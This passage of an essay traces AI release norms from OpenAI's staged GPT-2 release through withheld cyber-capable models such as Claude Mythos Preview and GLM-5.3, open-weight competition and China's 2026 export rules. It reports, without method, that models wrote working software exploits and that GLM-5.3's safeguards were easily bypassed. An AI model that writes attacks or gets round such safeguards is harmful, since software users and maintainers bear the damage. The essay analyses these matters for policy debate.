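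OpenAI also said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the new version, could change its plan to release the full model. In November, OpenAI reported that the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. It released the full model anyway, having found no strong evidence of actual misuse. Readers had also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Others had released larger models by then, but OpenAI finished the sequence to give developers a "test case" of a complete staged release.

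As a test case, the staged release of GPT-2 had a serious gap because OpenAI never said in advance what would make it stop. The Middlebury result seems like a finding that might have stopped the release, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fallen short of some limit or whether there was no limit. The comparison of credibility scores also made the last step look small. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the version before it, but 0.84 higher than the version OpenAI had released in May.

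### Practising caution before it is needed

The most common defence of OpenAI in 2019 was that researchers should get used to being careful while mistakes still did little harm. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that AI researchers would eventually produce something that people could use to do serious harm, and asked whether they should "just wait until that happens" to decide how to handle it. Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had been an intern at OpenAI, suggested a workshop on publication norms and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before releasing anything.

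Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made much the same argument in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang's request for publication. He thought the field should practise on "lower-consequence examples" to prepare for harder ones. He expected someone to publish a copy within a few months and accepted that the governments and large companies with most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own. His argument therefore holds even if withholding GPT-2 had no direct benefit.

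Jeremy Howard weighed this kind of precedent against the loss of defences. He estimated that a copy of the model would need about 80 graphics chips for a month and cost $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. He thought this would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare. Security researchers call an attack without such warning a "zero-day", and Howard wasn't sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

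But a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could afford $100,000, even if a small organisation couldn't. Howard thought the only practical defence against such a government was for many people to use the same tools to identify its propaganda and respond to it. Withholding the model would delay the attack but also weaken the defence, and he couldn't decide which mattered more. By 2023 he was relying mainly on the defensive argument, writing that broad participation would let people with more kinds of expertise "help identify and counter threats".

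Connor Leahy had more at stake than the commentators because he had a model to publish. He announced that he would release his copy of GPT-2 on 1 July 2019 and invited people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with Clark and two other OpenAI researchers gave him a lot to think about but didn't persuade him. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Leahy concluded that "this isn't just about GPT2". He believed that somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to have accepted some safety norms by then. He wanted them to be able to delay a release for safety reasons without ridicule or damage to their careers, even if their worries turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, he thought, they would compete to take fewer precautions.

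By this time Leahy knew that his copy was much worse than GPT-2. His *Addendum* says that someone might still use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it "would undermine my overall message either way". He called the decision to withhold it mostly symbolic. Because he had very little harm to prevent, his decision is unusually clear evidence that the argument about precedent could persuade someone. But it was an easy test of the norm, since a student who withholds a faulty model gives up some attention, while a company may give up a great deal of money by withholding its best product.

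Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that trained large language models and published their weights. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done "the moment the paper was published", because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. But it would not have released a "truly unprecedentedly large model", with perhaps a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. The group kept Leahy's principle but set a very high limit. GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks on browser software, has less than a thousandth of that many weights. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he has since become US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that tries to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

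Lowe's proposal has had more lasting success than OpenAI's. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry mostly abandoned gradual release in favour of testing a model, adding safeguards and then launching it. Companies now publish long documents about their tests, and these documents are roughly the checklist Lowe wanted. It is hard to say how much of this began with GPT-2, because later models gave companies many other reasons to test. Clark and Amodei are at least a plausible connection, since they helped write the 2019 announcement and then founded a company known for such documents.

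### The cost of a false alarm

Other researchers thought OpenAI was setting a bad example by warning people without good evidence. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* quotes her calling the decision "malicious BS" and the "opposite of open". The Next Web accused OpenAI of manipulating the press, intentionally or not, and complained that the AI community was arguing about exaggerated news coverage instead of discussing how to detect fake text.

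The worry about precedent here is that if a developer announces a danger that doesn't materialise, people may ignore later warnings from that developer or anyone else, even correct ones.

Lowe took the accusation of publicity-seeking seriously. He pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model and that, as a non-profit, it could gain donations from publicity. He knew many of the people involved and believed they were sincere, but said he couldn't prove it. He thought the questions they raised deserved attention even if their main motive was greed. He was more worried about famous researchers who joked sarcastically about the decision, because students would learn from them not to take the social effects of AI seriously.

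OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was also more hesitant than people remember. The company wrote in its announcement that it was "not sure that it is the right decision", and the phrase "too dangerous to release", which journalists still attribute to OpenAI, doesn't appear there. Such reports can easily make a precaution sound like a prediction. If a developer delays every model that it thinks has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and its estimates are exactly right, nine out of ten delays will look like false alarms. The policy might still be sensible, just as fire insurance is sensible for people whose houses never burn down.

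Anandkumar's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write a news story, but had done little to show that the model would be useful for the other kinds of misuse the company listed. OpenAI could have expressed the same uncertainty and still run more experiments before the announcement.

### Does withholding make secrecy normal?

In The Gradient, Hugh Zhang objected that OpenAI's new policy might encourage others to stop sharing their work. He argued that AI research had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code instead of recreating it, and that OpenAI's earlier openness had encouraged this sharing. He believed OpenAI was the first AI laboratory to refuse to open-source its work "in the name of safety".

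Companies had been making similar decisions for other reasons, or without giving reasons. Lowe noted that some industrial laboratories had teams who reviewed research before release, but that outsiders had "no idea what norms they are using". When DeepMind announced WaveNet, a model that produced very realistic speech, it didn't discuss the ethical implications. OpenAI's decision was more secretive than normal academic practice but more open than normal corporate practice, since OpenAI published its reasons and invited criticism. Other developers could have copied either the secrecy or the openness.

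As Zhang had feared, the Grover team and Hugging Face followed OpenAI, but only for a while. Over a longer period, he was right about OpenAI, which released no more language model weights until gpt-oss in 2025, but wrong about the field as a whole, since Meta, Mistral and many Chinese companies published theirs.

The GPT-2 release probably explains little of OpenAI's later secrecy. It ended with OpenAI publishing the full weights, which makes it an odd precedent for keeping weights private permanently. OpenAI also had a growing commercial reason to keep them private, and would have had one without GPT-2.

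### Clark's second thoughts

Five years later, Jack Clark, who had managed OpenAI's public explanation of the decision, thought OpenAI had been right about the kinds of misuse to expect but wrong about how soon. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still go bankrupt waiting for it. Clark wrote that the predicted dangers would arrive "at some point", but that people like him had a poor record of forecasting their date, scale and severity. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses those forecasts to justify policies today.

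Clark (2024), in his newsletter *Import AI*, also accepted much of the criticism about evidence. OpenAI had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others but had run no experiment to support the warning. He found its comparison of synthetic and real news articles more helpful because it gave people a fact to discuss. He added that he and his colleagues had too readily assumed that people around the world would do what they could imagine doing themselves.

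Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had made people more eager to replicate it, and that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published it. This is quite plausible for Gokaslan and Cohen, who wanted to show that the policy didn't work. Clark names Grover as an example, but the explanation fits the Grover team poorly, because they were also cautious about releasing their largest model. Fewer replications wouldn't have meant less access either, since people could have downloaded the original.

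He was most emphatic about cost. He assumed that GPT-2 had cost up to $100,000 to train in 2019 and calculated that an equivalent would cost no more than $500 in 2024. He concluded that "you cannot control a technology" whose price falls so quickly. On his figures, the cost halved about every eight months. This decline is a strong argument against trying to withhold an ability permanently, but a much weaker one against a short delay, because the cost of copying GPT-2 would have fallen by a little over half during the nine months of its staged release.

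Clark also drew a lesson about governments, arguing that they rarely give power back, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will have in future. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to release, or pause AI development worldwide. He advised people to support a few measures that would be useful however AI developed. He still favoured the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments measure what AI systems can do and how they spread.

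Governments have since adopted that recommendation. The British and American institutes now publish regular tests, without which the argument over Kimi K3 would have depended mostly on the companies' own claims. The US government suspended Fable 5 using powers it already had, which gave some support to Clark's fear about power. Yet a month later Clark signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which did not ask for a halt but was closer to the policies he had doubted in 2024.

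### From larger models to more users

"Staged release" has changed meaning since 2019. For GPT-2, each stage was a larger model that anyone could download. Most leading models since then have been closed, so the term now usually means that a developer first lets a small group use a model through its service and later admits more users. The developer may also withhold some features, such as fine-tuning, until it has seen how people use the rest. In 2019 OpenAI treated sharing unreleased models with selected partners as separate from staged release, but that practice is closer to what the term means now.

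The two methods produce different information. Under the original method, the public could experiment freely with each version, so OpenAI might see real misuse. But it could learn only about smaller models and had to assume the next one would be similar. That assumption would have been wrong for hacking in 2026. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A developer could have watched people use Opus 4.6 for months without learning much about what they could do with its successor.

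Under the newer method, the first users test the model that everyone else will eventually get, and the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. However, the developer chooses first users it trusts, so their use may show what the model can do without showing how criminals would use it. A developer of open-weight models can begin the same way, but it can't take the weights back after publishing them in the last stage.

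### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic had far better evidence about Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had about GPT-2. The Decoder reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, widely used video-processing software, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote a working attack for it without human help.

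These were Anthropic's own results, but people outside the company had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, said AI-generated reports of flaws had recently gone from "slop" to useful. The old suspicion that developers withhold models for publicity also persisted. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he expected the caution was justified this time.

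Anthropic withheld the model from the public completely. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It planned to develop safeguards on a less capable model and then release models of this class more widely. About two months later, it launched Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. The delay gave the partners time to find and report many flaws, but nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented.

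Z.ai made a smaller concession that August. When it launched GLM-5.3 on the 14th, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks to complete safety tests. The model's ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. On a six-hour test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Claude Mythos 5 completed 247.

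Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service during those two weeks, but only vetted security partners got its most sensitive attack features. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that this restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for their most capable hacking models. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

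Z.ai's explanation for the delay was more novel than the delay itself. A month earlier, Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights ten or eleven days after the model's launch, so Z.ai's precaution added perhaps a few days to an ordinary release schedule. The safety work also did not make the model hard to misuse, since its safeguards were still easy to bypass.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
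|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Convincing articles and a mostly untested list of misuses | Serious flaws in major software and 181 working attacks on Firefox | ExploitBench score up from 24.4% to 54.4% |
| What the developer withheld | Weights of the larger versions | All public access | Weights and some attack features |
| For how long | Almost nine months | About two months, until Fable 5 | About two weeks |
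| What happened next | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | An open-weight model matched it in under five months | Researchers easily bypassed its safeguards |

OpenAI had the weakest evidence and waited the longest, partly because it had little to lose. GPT-2 was a research project with no customers. Anthropic could sell other models while it restricted Mythos Preview, and it charged its partners for using the model once they had spent their free credits. Z.ai was in a weaker position, with finances that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek called "completely unsustainable". Leahy wanted norms for this situation, in which a company has good reason to wait but can't easily afford to.

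Z.ai's example, or the same public pressure, may have influenced Moonshot's attempt in October to weaken its next model's hacking ability.

### When an old false alarm counts against a new warning

After Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that people had called open-weight models extremely dangerous in 2019, because of GPT-2, and again in 2023, because of GPT-4. "Both of these waves came and went," he wrote. He used this history to argue against general restrictions on open models, but didn't claim that it showed Mythos Preview was harmless. He found the new danger "far more tangible" than the hypothetical ones of 2023. He also said that image models had already crossed a line by letting people make fake sexual images of others without their consent.

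False alarms give people a reason to trust a forecaster less. Suppose you think a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful one warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, while a careless one warns about 80% of both. If this forecaster warns about two models and both turn out to be harmless, the chance that he is careless rises from 50% to about 98%. His third warning should then barely change your opinion of whether the third model is dangerous.

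Learning to ignore what a forecaster says shouldn't reassure you, because you still have to judge the danger from other evidence. There was little of it in 2019, when the case for danger rested largely on OpenAI's judgement about how people would use GPT-2. The case against Mythos Preview rests on software flaws that the maintainers can check for themselves. Even somebody who thought Amodei and Clark had been foolish about GPT-2 would have to account for those flaws, including the one in OpenBSD.

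A record of harmless releases is also weaker evidence about a much stronger model than about another of the same strength. People who point to the record and people who fear the next model can both be right. For example, if there is a 50% chance that one of ten generations of models will be the first to cause a disaster, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each has a 5% chance. If the first two prove harmless, the chance of a disaster somewhere in the series falls to about 44%, but the chance that the third generation causes it rises slightly, to about 5.6%, because two of the alternatives have been ruled out.

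Past failed warnings matter most when a new warning repeats their reasoning. In 2019 people reasoned that GPT-2 could write plausible articles cheaply and that propaganda would therefore increase. Lambert thinks misinformation had "different bottlenecks", meaning that a shortage of text hadn't been limiting propagandists. The same could be true of hacking. Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws, but that leads to many more successful attacks only if a shortage of such flaws was limiting attackers. In autumn 2026 attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses, so a shortage of unknown ones often wasn't limiting them. GPT-2's history is therefore a fair reason to doubt predictions of how much harm a model like Mythos Preview will cause, but not measurements of what it can do.

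## Early assumptions about who would share what, and why

People argued hard about the example OpenAI was setting with GPT-2 because they assumed the leading laboratories would decide how open the field was. OpenAI's founders had assumed much the same in 2015, when they expected to do some of the best work in AI and give it away. Critics like Alexander tried to talk them out of it. In 2026 the leading laboratories keep their best models closed, and the strongest models that anyone can download come from companies a few months behind them, most of them Chinese. These companies also share something different from what OpenAI's founders promised.

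### Papers and weights

A paper explains how to build a system, but readers must then pay to build it themselves. Applying the method in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper took millions of dollars. Weights let people use a system that somebody has already built, so anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it on rented chips the same day, though they may learn little about how to build a better model.

Alexander's warning about Dr. Amoral therefore applies only partly to open weights. Weights make it easier than papers did for a careless stranger to operate a powerful system, but they do less to help him overtake the careful researcher, because he gets her finished system without most of the discoveries behind it. Bostrom's worry that openness would make the AI race closer was also mainly about sharing ideas. A company can improve on algorithms it copies from a rival. If it only downloads the rival's model,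 it will fall behind again unless it can do its own research or the rival publishes another model.

Altman's hope of putting AI in everyone's hands is more realistic when developers release weights. If OpenAI had shared only papers and code, only people who could afford to train a model would have had one. Krakovna's advice also applies to weights with little change, since she mostly worried that people could run a dangerous system. The founders' promise about patents matters much less now. Developers instead set conditions through the licences on their weights.

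Weights also go out of date faster than ideas. The transformer is still in use after nine years, but few people would choose a model from 2023 today. A good idea published once can help other researchers for years, while people who rely on open weights need somebody to keep paying for new models and giving them away. The developers' motives therefore matter more than they did in 2015.

Meta's release of OPT-175B, its equivalent of GPT-3, in May 2022 was closer to the old idea of openness than most releases since. Giansiracusa's *In the Name of Openness* (2022) reports that Meta trained the model entirely on publicly available data and shared its training code and a logbook of the day-to-day work along with the weights. Only researchers who applied could get the full model, whereas anyone can download K3. Models are now available to many more people, but often with less information about how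 they were made.

### "Yup"

At least one of OpenAI's founders expected its openness to be temporary. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, emailed Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the danger to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the documents in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

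Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever replied with an accurate summary of Alexander's argument about a hard takeoff. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it approached its goal. He took the company's name to mean that everybody would benefit from AI once it existed, but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis wrote to him.

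Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, but he accepted Alexander's conclusion for the long term. The only reason he gave for openness was hiring, which the founders hadn't emphasised in public. They had told Levy that many AIs would keep one another in check. Sutskever's reply shows that a founder could support sharing everything without believing that it made the world safer, but it was short and concerned one article, so it doesn't prove that the public reason was insincere.

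The email also changed what OpenAI had to share to count as open. In December the founders had promised papers, code and patents. Under Sutskever's definition, a company could keep all its research secret and still be open if enough people benefited from its products. OpenAI (2024) relied on this definition when it defended itself against Musk's lawsuit, pointing to the free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used. It quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that Musk had never expected it to open-source human-level AI. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, which Willison (2024) included when he quoted the passage the next day. Musk had been complaining since at least February 2020, when he tweeted that "OpenAI should be more open imo".

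### The Charter, and the need for money

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI made public part of what Sutskever had told his colleagues, that it expected to publish less over time. It gave safety and security as the reasons and didn't mention recruitment or money.

But OpenAI recounted in 2024 that by early 2017 it had begun to think that building human-level AI would take billions of dollars a year. Its founders had announced a billion dollars in pledges, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Those donations would have paid for fewer than three projects like GPT-3, by Rethink Priorities' estimate of what it cost. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars a year has to sell something instead of living on donations and giving its results away, and a model is much harder to sell once anyone can download it.

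When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface in 2020, it explained openly that money was part of the decision. Giansiracusa quotes its three reasons for not publishing the model:

- Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
- The model was so large that few organisations could run it, so an interface would help smaller businesses more than the weights would.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model it had already published.

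The need for money has grown, but the argument that small businesses need the original developer to run models for them is much weaker today, because cloud companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. The argument about misuse still holds, though Giansiracusa doubted how much restricting access achieved for text. OpenAI's cheapest version already wrote about 10,000 words for a penny, so a propagandist could afford plenty, and catching him would be as difficult as moderating a social network.

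OpenAI became less open as its models improved, as Sutskever had said it should, but not only for the reason he gave. His argument was about a hard takeoff, and nobody thought GPT-3 was about to cause one. No one can say how open OpenAI would have stayed if training had remained cheap.

### OpenAI and Meta publish their second-best models

Sutskever had wanted openness to attract researchers, but when OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, it was mainly trying to attract customers. Analysts had told Tech Brew that spring that most companies began experimenting with AI by using open-weight models, which were usually cheaper to run. Matthieu Lavergne, a French venture capitalist, explained that the more developers use a company's free model, the more potential buyers the company has for its paid ones.

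OpenAI kept the weights of the more capable GPT-5 private, so this wasn't a return to the founders' plan. Meta has ended up in a similar position. It had been the best-known American defender of open weights, and in 2024 Zuckerberg promoted them as a safeguard against concentrated power. But Meta then published no new open model for more than a year, and its new flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta declined to publish the model's weights earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns.

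On 10 August Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It has 30 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as K3, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by Muse Spark. Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark itself, and announced the release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the published model, which has 816 billion weights, is the same as Muse Spark 1.2. Three days earlier Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model whose weights it did not publish. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta itself said Muse Spark Open fell short of Muse Wonder.

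Meta is therefore a serious publisher of open weights again, but it keeps its best model for itself, as OpenAI does. *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model* (Scott, 2026) reports that Meta's board is also adopting rules under which independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing a model. These directors could decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, a decision the founders of OpenAI didn't plan for in 2015.

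*Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Muse Glimmer. He complained that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data", and he asked the government to loosen them. He may be right about data, but Chinese developers are at a serious disadvantage in getting chips.

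### Why Chinese companies give away their best work

By September 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), Kimi K3 (Moonshot), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). American laboratories mostly publish models weaker than their best, if any, while the leading Chinese companies have been publishing their best.

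Chinese developers release their models' weights partly because they don't have enough chips. When K3 launched, Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use it. Once it published the weights, companies with spare capacity could run the model for their own customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Scientific American that this makes available computing power that other people have paid for. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access through its own interface. American export controls have limited the supply of chips to China since 2022, and Chan thinks they make open release more attractive but don't fully explain it.

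The tighter chip controls that Amodei wants would probably make Chinese models worse, because their developers would have less computing power for training. But those developers would also have fewer chips for serving customers, which would give them more reason to publish the models they do train. Amodei might accept this, since he worries more about secret Chinese military models than about published ones, but people who worry mainly about criminals downloading open weights might not.

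Chinese companies also publish to become known. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks other start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek won with R1 that an open release helps them find investors and talent. Sutskever's reason therefore still applies, but to different companies. Alibaba has a further motive because it sells cloud computing, and people who build on its Qwen models may buy more of it.

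A free model also hurts competitors who charge for theirs. Webster suggests that officials in Beijing may enjoy this, since American chip controls are meant to hold China back and cheap Chinese models threaten American companies' high prices. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called K3 a very good model but warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". By the end of the month, OpenAI had nevertheless signed the industry letter supporting open weights.

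Most of these are motives for a company that is behind. If Moonshot had the best model and enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it, it could charge a high price and would have less to gain from giving the model away. Z.ai's weak finances could push it to stop sharing sooner, because other companies can sell access to its models without paying for the training. As Bostrom noted, a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes. OpenAI did, and there is little reason to expect Chinese companies to behave differently if they take the lead.

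### What Xi said

The Chinese government could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their models before any company chose to stop. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people took this as a promise that China would keep publishing its models.

Webster disagrees. He points out that the second of Xi's four views on AI was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi also ended his speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" appeared in China's national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, so it means more than publishing weights. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both development and security and hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

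His reading fits what officials had been doing in private. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Concern about American models like Mythos had made the officials more eager to protect China's own technology. The same day, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that policy analysts had warned the rules might change soon.

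Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents using open models, because the best ones need hardware costing up to millions of dollars and anyone trying to reach the Chinese public online has to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks the threat of cyberattacks on China is more likely to provoke a crackdown. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights eight days after his article appeared.

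### The export rules of October 2026

Two months later, in a joint announcement dated 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). They invited comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately.

Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, report how the ministry's spokesperson explained the AI rules:

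| What a Chinese company wants to do | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Sell foreigners access through an interface, website or app | Nothing, even if the model is restricted |
| Publish AI technology as open source | An automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | An automatic licence may be available |
| Otherwise install a restricted model on servers abroad | An export licence |
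| Export technology for AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Not allowed |

Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the export rules. A spokesperson said that exporters with automatic licences could basically export as soon as they filed. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

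So far this is much less strict than the July reports suggested. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the registration requirement was in force. If officials had wanted to block a release over its hacking ability, this would have been an obvious one to block.

But the rules give the government a way to stop later ones. When a company has to file before publishing, officials learn what is coming, and they could start deciding each application instead of granting the licence automatically. The list may also give them grounds to refuse, because it restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and bans technology for AI-driven malware. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls cover models "containing restricted technology" when companies deploy them overseas. A general model like GLM-5.3 can find flaws and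 write attacks, so much will depend on whether officials treat such skills as listed technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on the country's sensitive data.

China and the United States have treated the sale of access to AI models in opposite ways. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the American directive of June covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though Anthropic was only selling access to them. China's draft exempts such access and covers the transfer of the model itself. This approach makes sense if Beijing's priority is to keep control of the technology, because a Chinese company can cut off a foreign customer who uses its online service but not one who has downloaded the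 weights.

### When the publisher isn't the leader

Alexander had only a small audience to persuade, and he was surprisingly successful. Within about two weeks, Hassabis had recommended his post to Musk, and Sutskever had accepted its conclusion. OpenAI later closed its best models, and Anthropic never opened its own. Yet anyone can now download a model that would have been far ahead of any laboratory's best two years ago. The early arguments were mostly advice to the leaders, who don't decide what their followers publish.

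This also limits how well it would work to share early and close later, a plan Sutskever and Bostrom both considered. When OpenAI stopped sharing its newest work, it kept that work from careless developers, but others had already learned much from years of published research. Some of them became good enough to publish strong models themselves. The plan works best if all the leading developers stop sharing at about the same time, and neither man explained how to make that happen.

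National rules have a similar problem. If the United States banned its companies from publishing weights, Muse Spark Open's successors would disappear, along with OpenAI's open models and those of the start-up Thinking Machines, which released its first in July. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and whatever Z.ai and Moonshot publish next would still be available. The ban would remove many of the less dangerous open models and leave the ones that worry security agencies most. It would make more sense if China agreed to restrict its companies too, or if American developers were about to publish something stronger than any Chinese open model. Zuckerberg argues that restricting Americans' access to foreign open models wouldn't work either. In August neither the American nor the Chinese government was doing much to restrain its own publishers, and Scott reports that the Trump administration had told developers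 it would exempt open-weight models from voluntary safety tests.

Hedlin wants the United States to compete instead. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set performance and safety standards. He also proposes that closed developers sell these open-weight developers the right to distil their best models. He thinks that if America gave up on open weights, Chinese models would spread further and the risks would grow.

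His plan would do more for American influence than for safety. A hospital might well choose a safer American model over a Chinese one, but a criminal would choose whichever capable model was easiest to misuse. Hedlin's argument about methods is better. If American researchers learn to build safeguards that are hard to remove, they could share the technique with Chinese developers, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This would help only if Chinese developers used the technique, and Moonshot's attempt to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability suggests that at least one might.

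He also argues that the two countries could more easily agree on standards if both published advanced models, because each would be giving up something comparable. An American proposal to restrict open weights currently looks to China like an attempt to hold back its industry. That seems right, but the United States would be giving up a lot to gain a bargaining position, and its new models would add to the supply of open weights in the meantime.

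The Chinese government has more power over that supply than the US government does. If it stopped automatically approving open releases, people could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but the best new open weights would come from companies like Meta and Mistral. The capability lag would probably grow, and American developers could no longer assume that a Chinese company would soon publish whatever they withheld.

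## Early assumptions about the harms and about what makes release safe

The people arguing over who should share AI also had to guess how others would use it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it mainly expected people to use the model to write harmful text, such as fake news and spam. It then spent nine months checking whether anyone was doing so.

### Looking for misuse of GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* divides the people who might misuse a language model into three groups. Unskilled people might try misusing it out of curiosity or ideology. People who could program a little might build a product, such as a tool for flooding websites with spam. Skilled and well-funded groups, often working for governments, might use the model in a long campaign. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and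 consulted security experts and officials.

OpenAI found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but little sign that they were doing it. Most of the talk came from people who seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted it, and it had died down by mid-May 2019. Some people discussed spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code or documentation for putting the idea into practice. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

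This is fairly good evidence about amateurs and poor evidence about governments. OpenAI admitted that it could not easily observe the most skilled groups and had limited resources for trying. If 20 such groups had been secretly using the model and OpenAI had a 5% chance of noticing each one, there would have been a 36% chance that it noticed none of them.

OpenAI was right that GPT-2's writing could fool people. In Cornell's experiments, readers who noticed mistakes or missing sources in the model's articles often explained them away and still found the story credible because it sounded plausible. OpenAI also expected the danger to grow once the public had an easy interface for producing text in bulk, much as simple apps had made faked videos more dangerous. OpenAI later built such interfaces for GPT-3 and then ChatGPT.

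### From propaganda to hacking and viruses

By 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of severe harm (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), but not propaganda.

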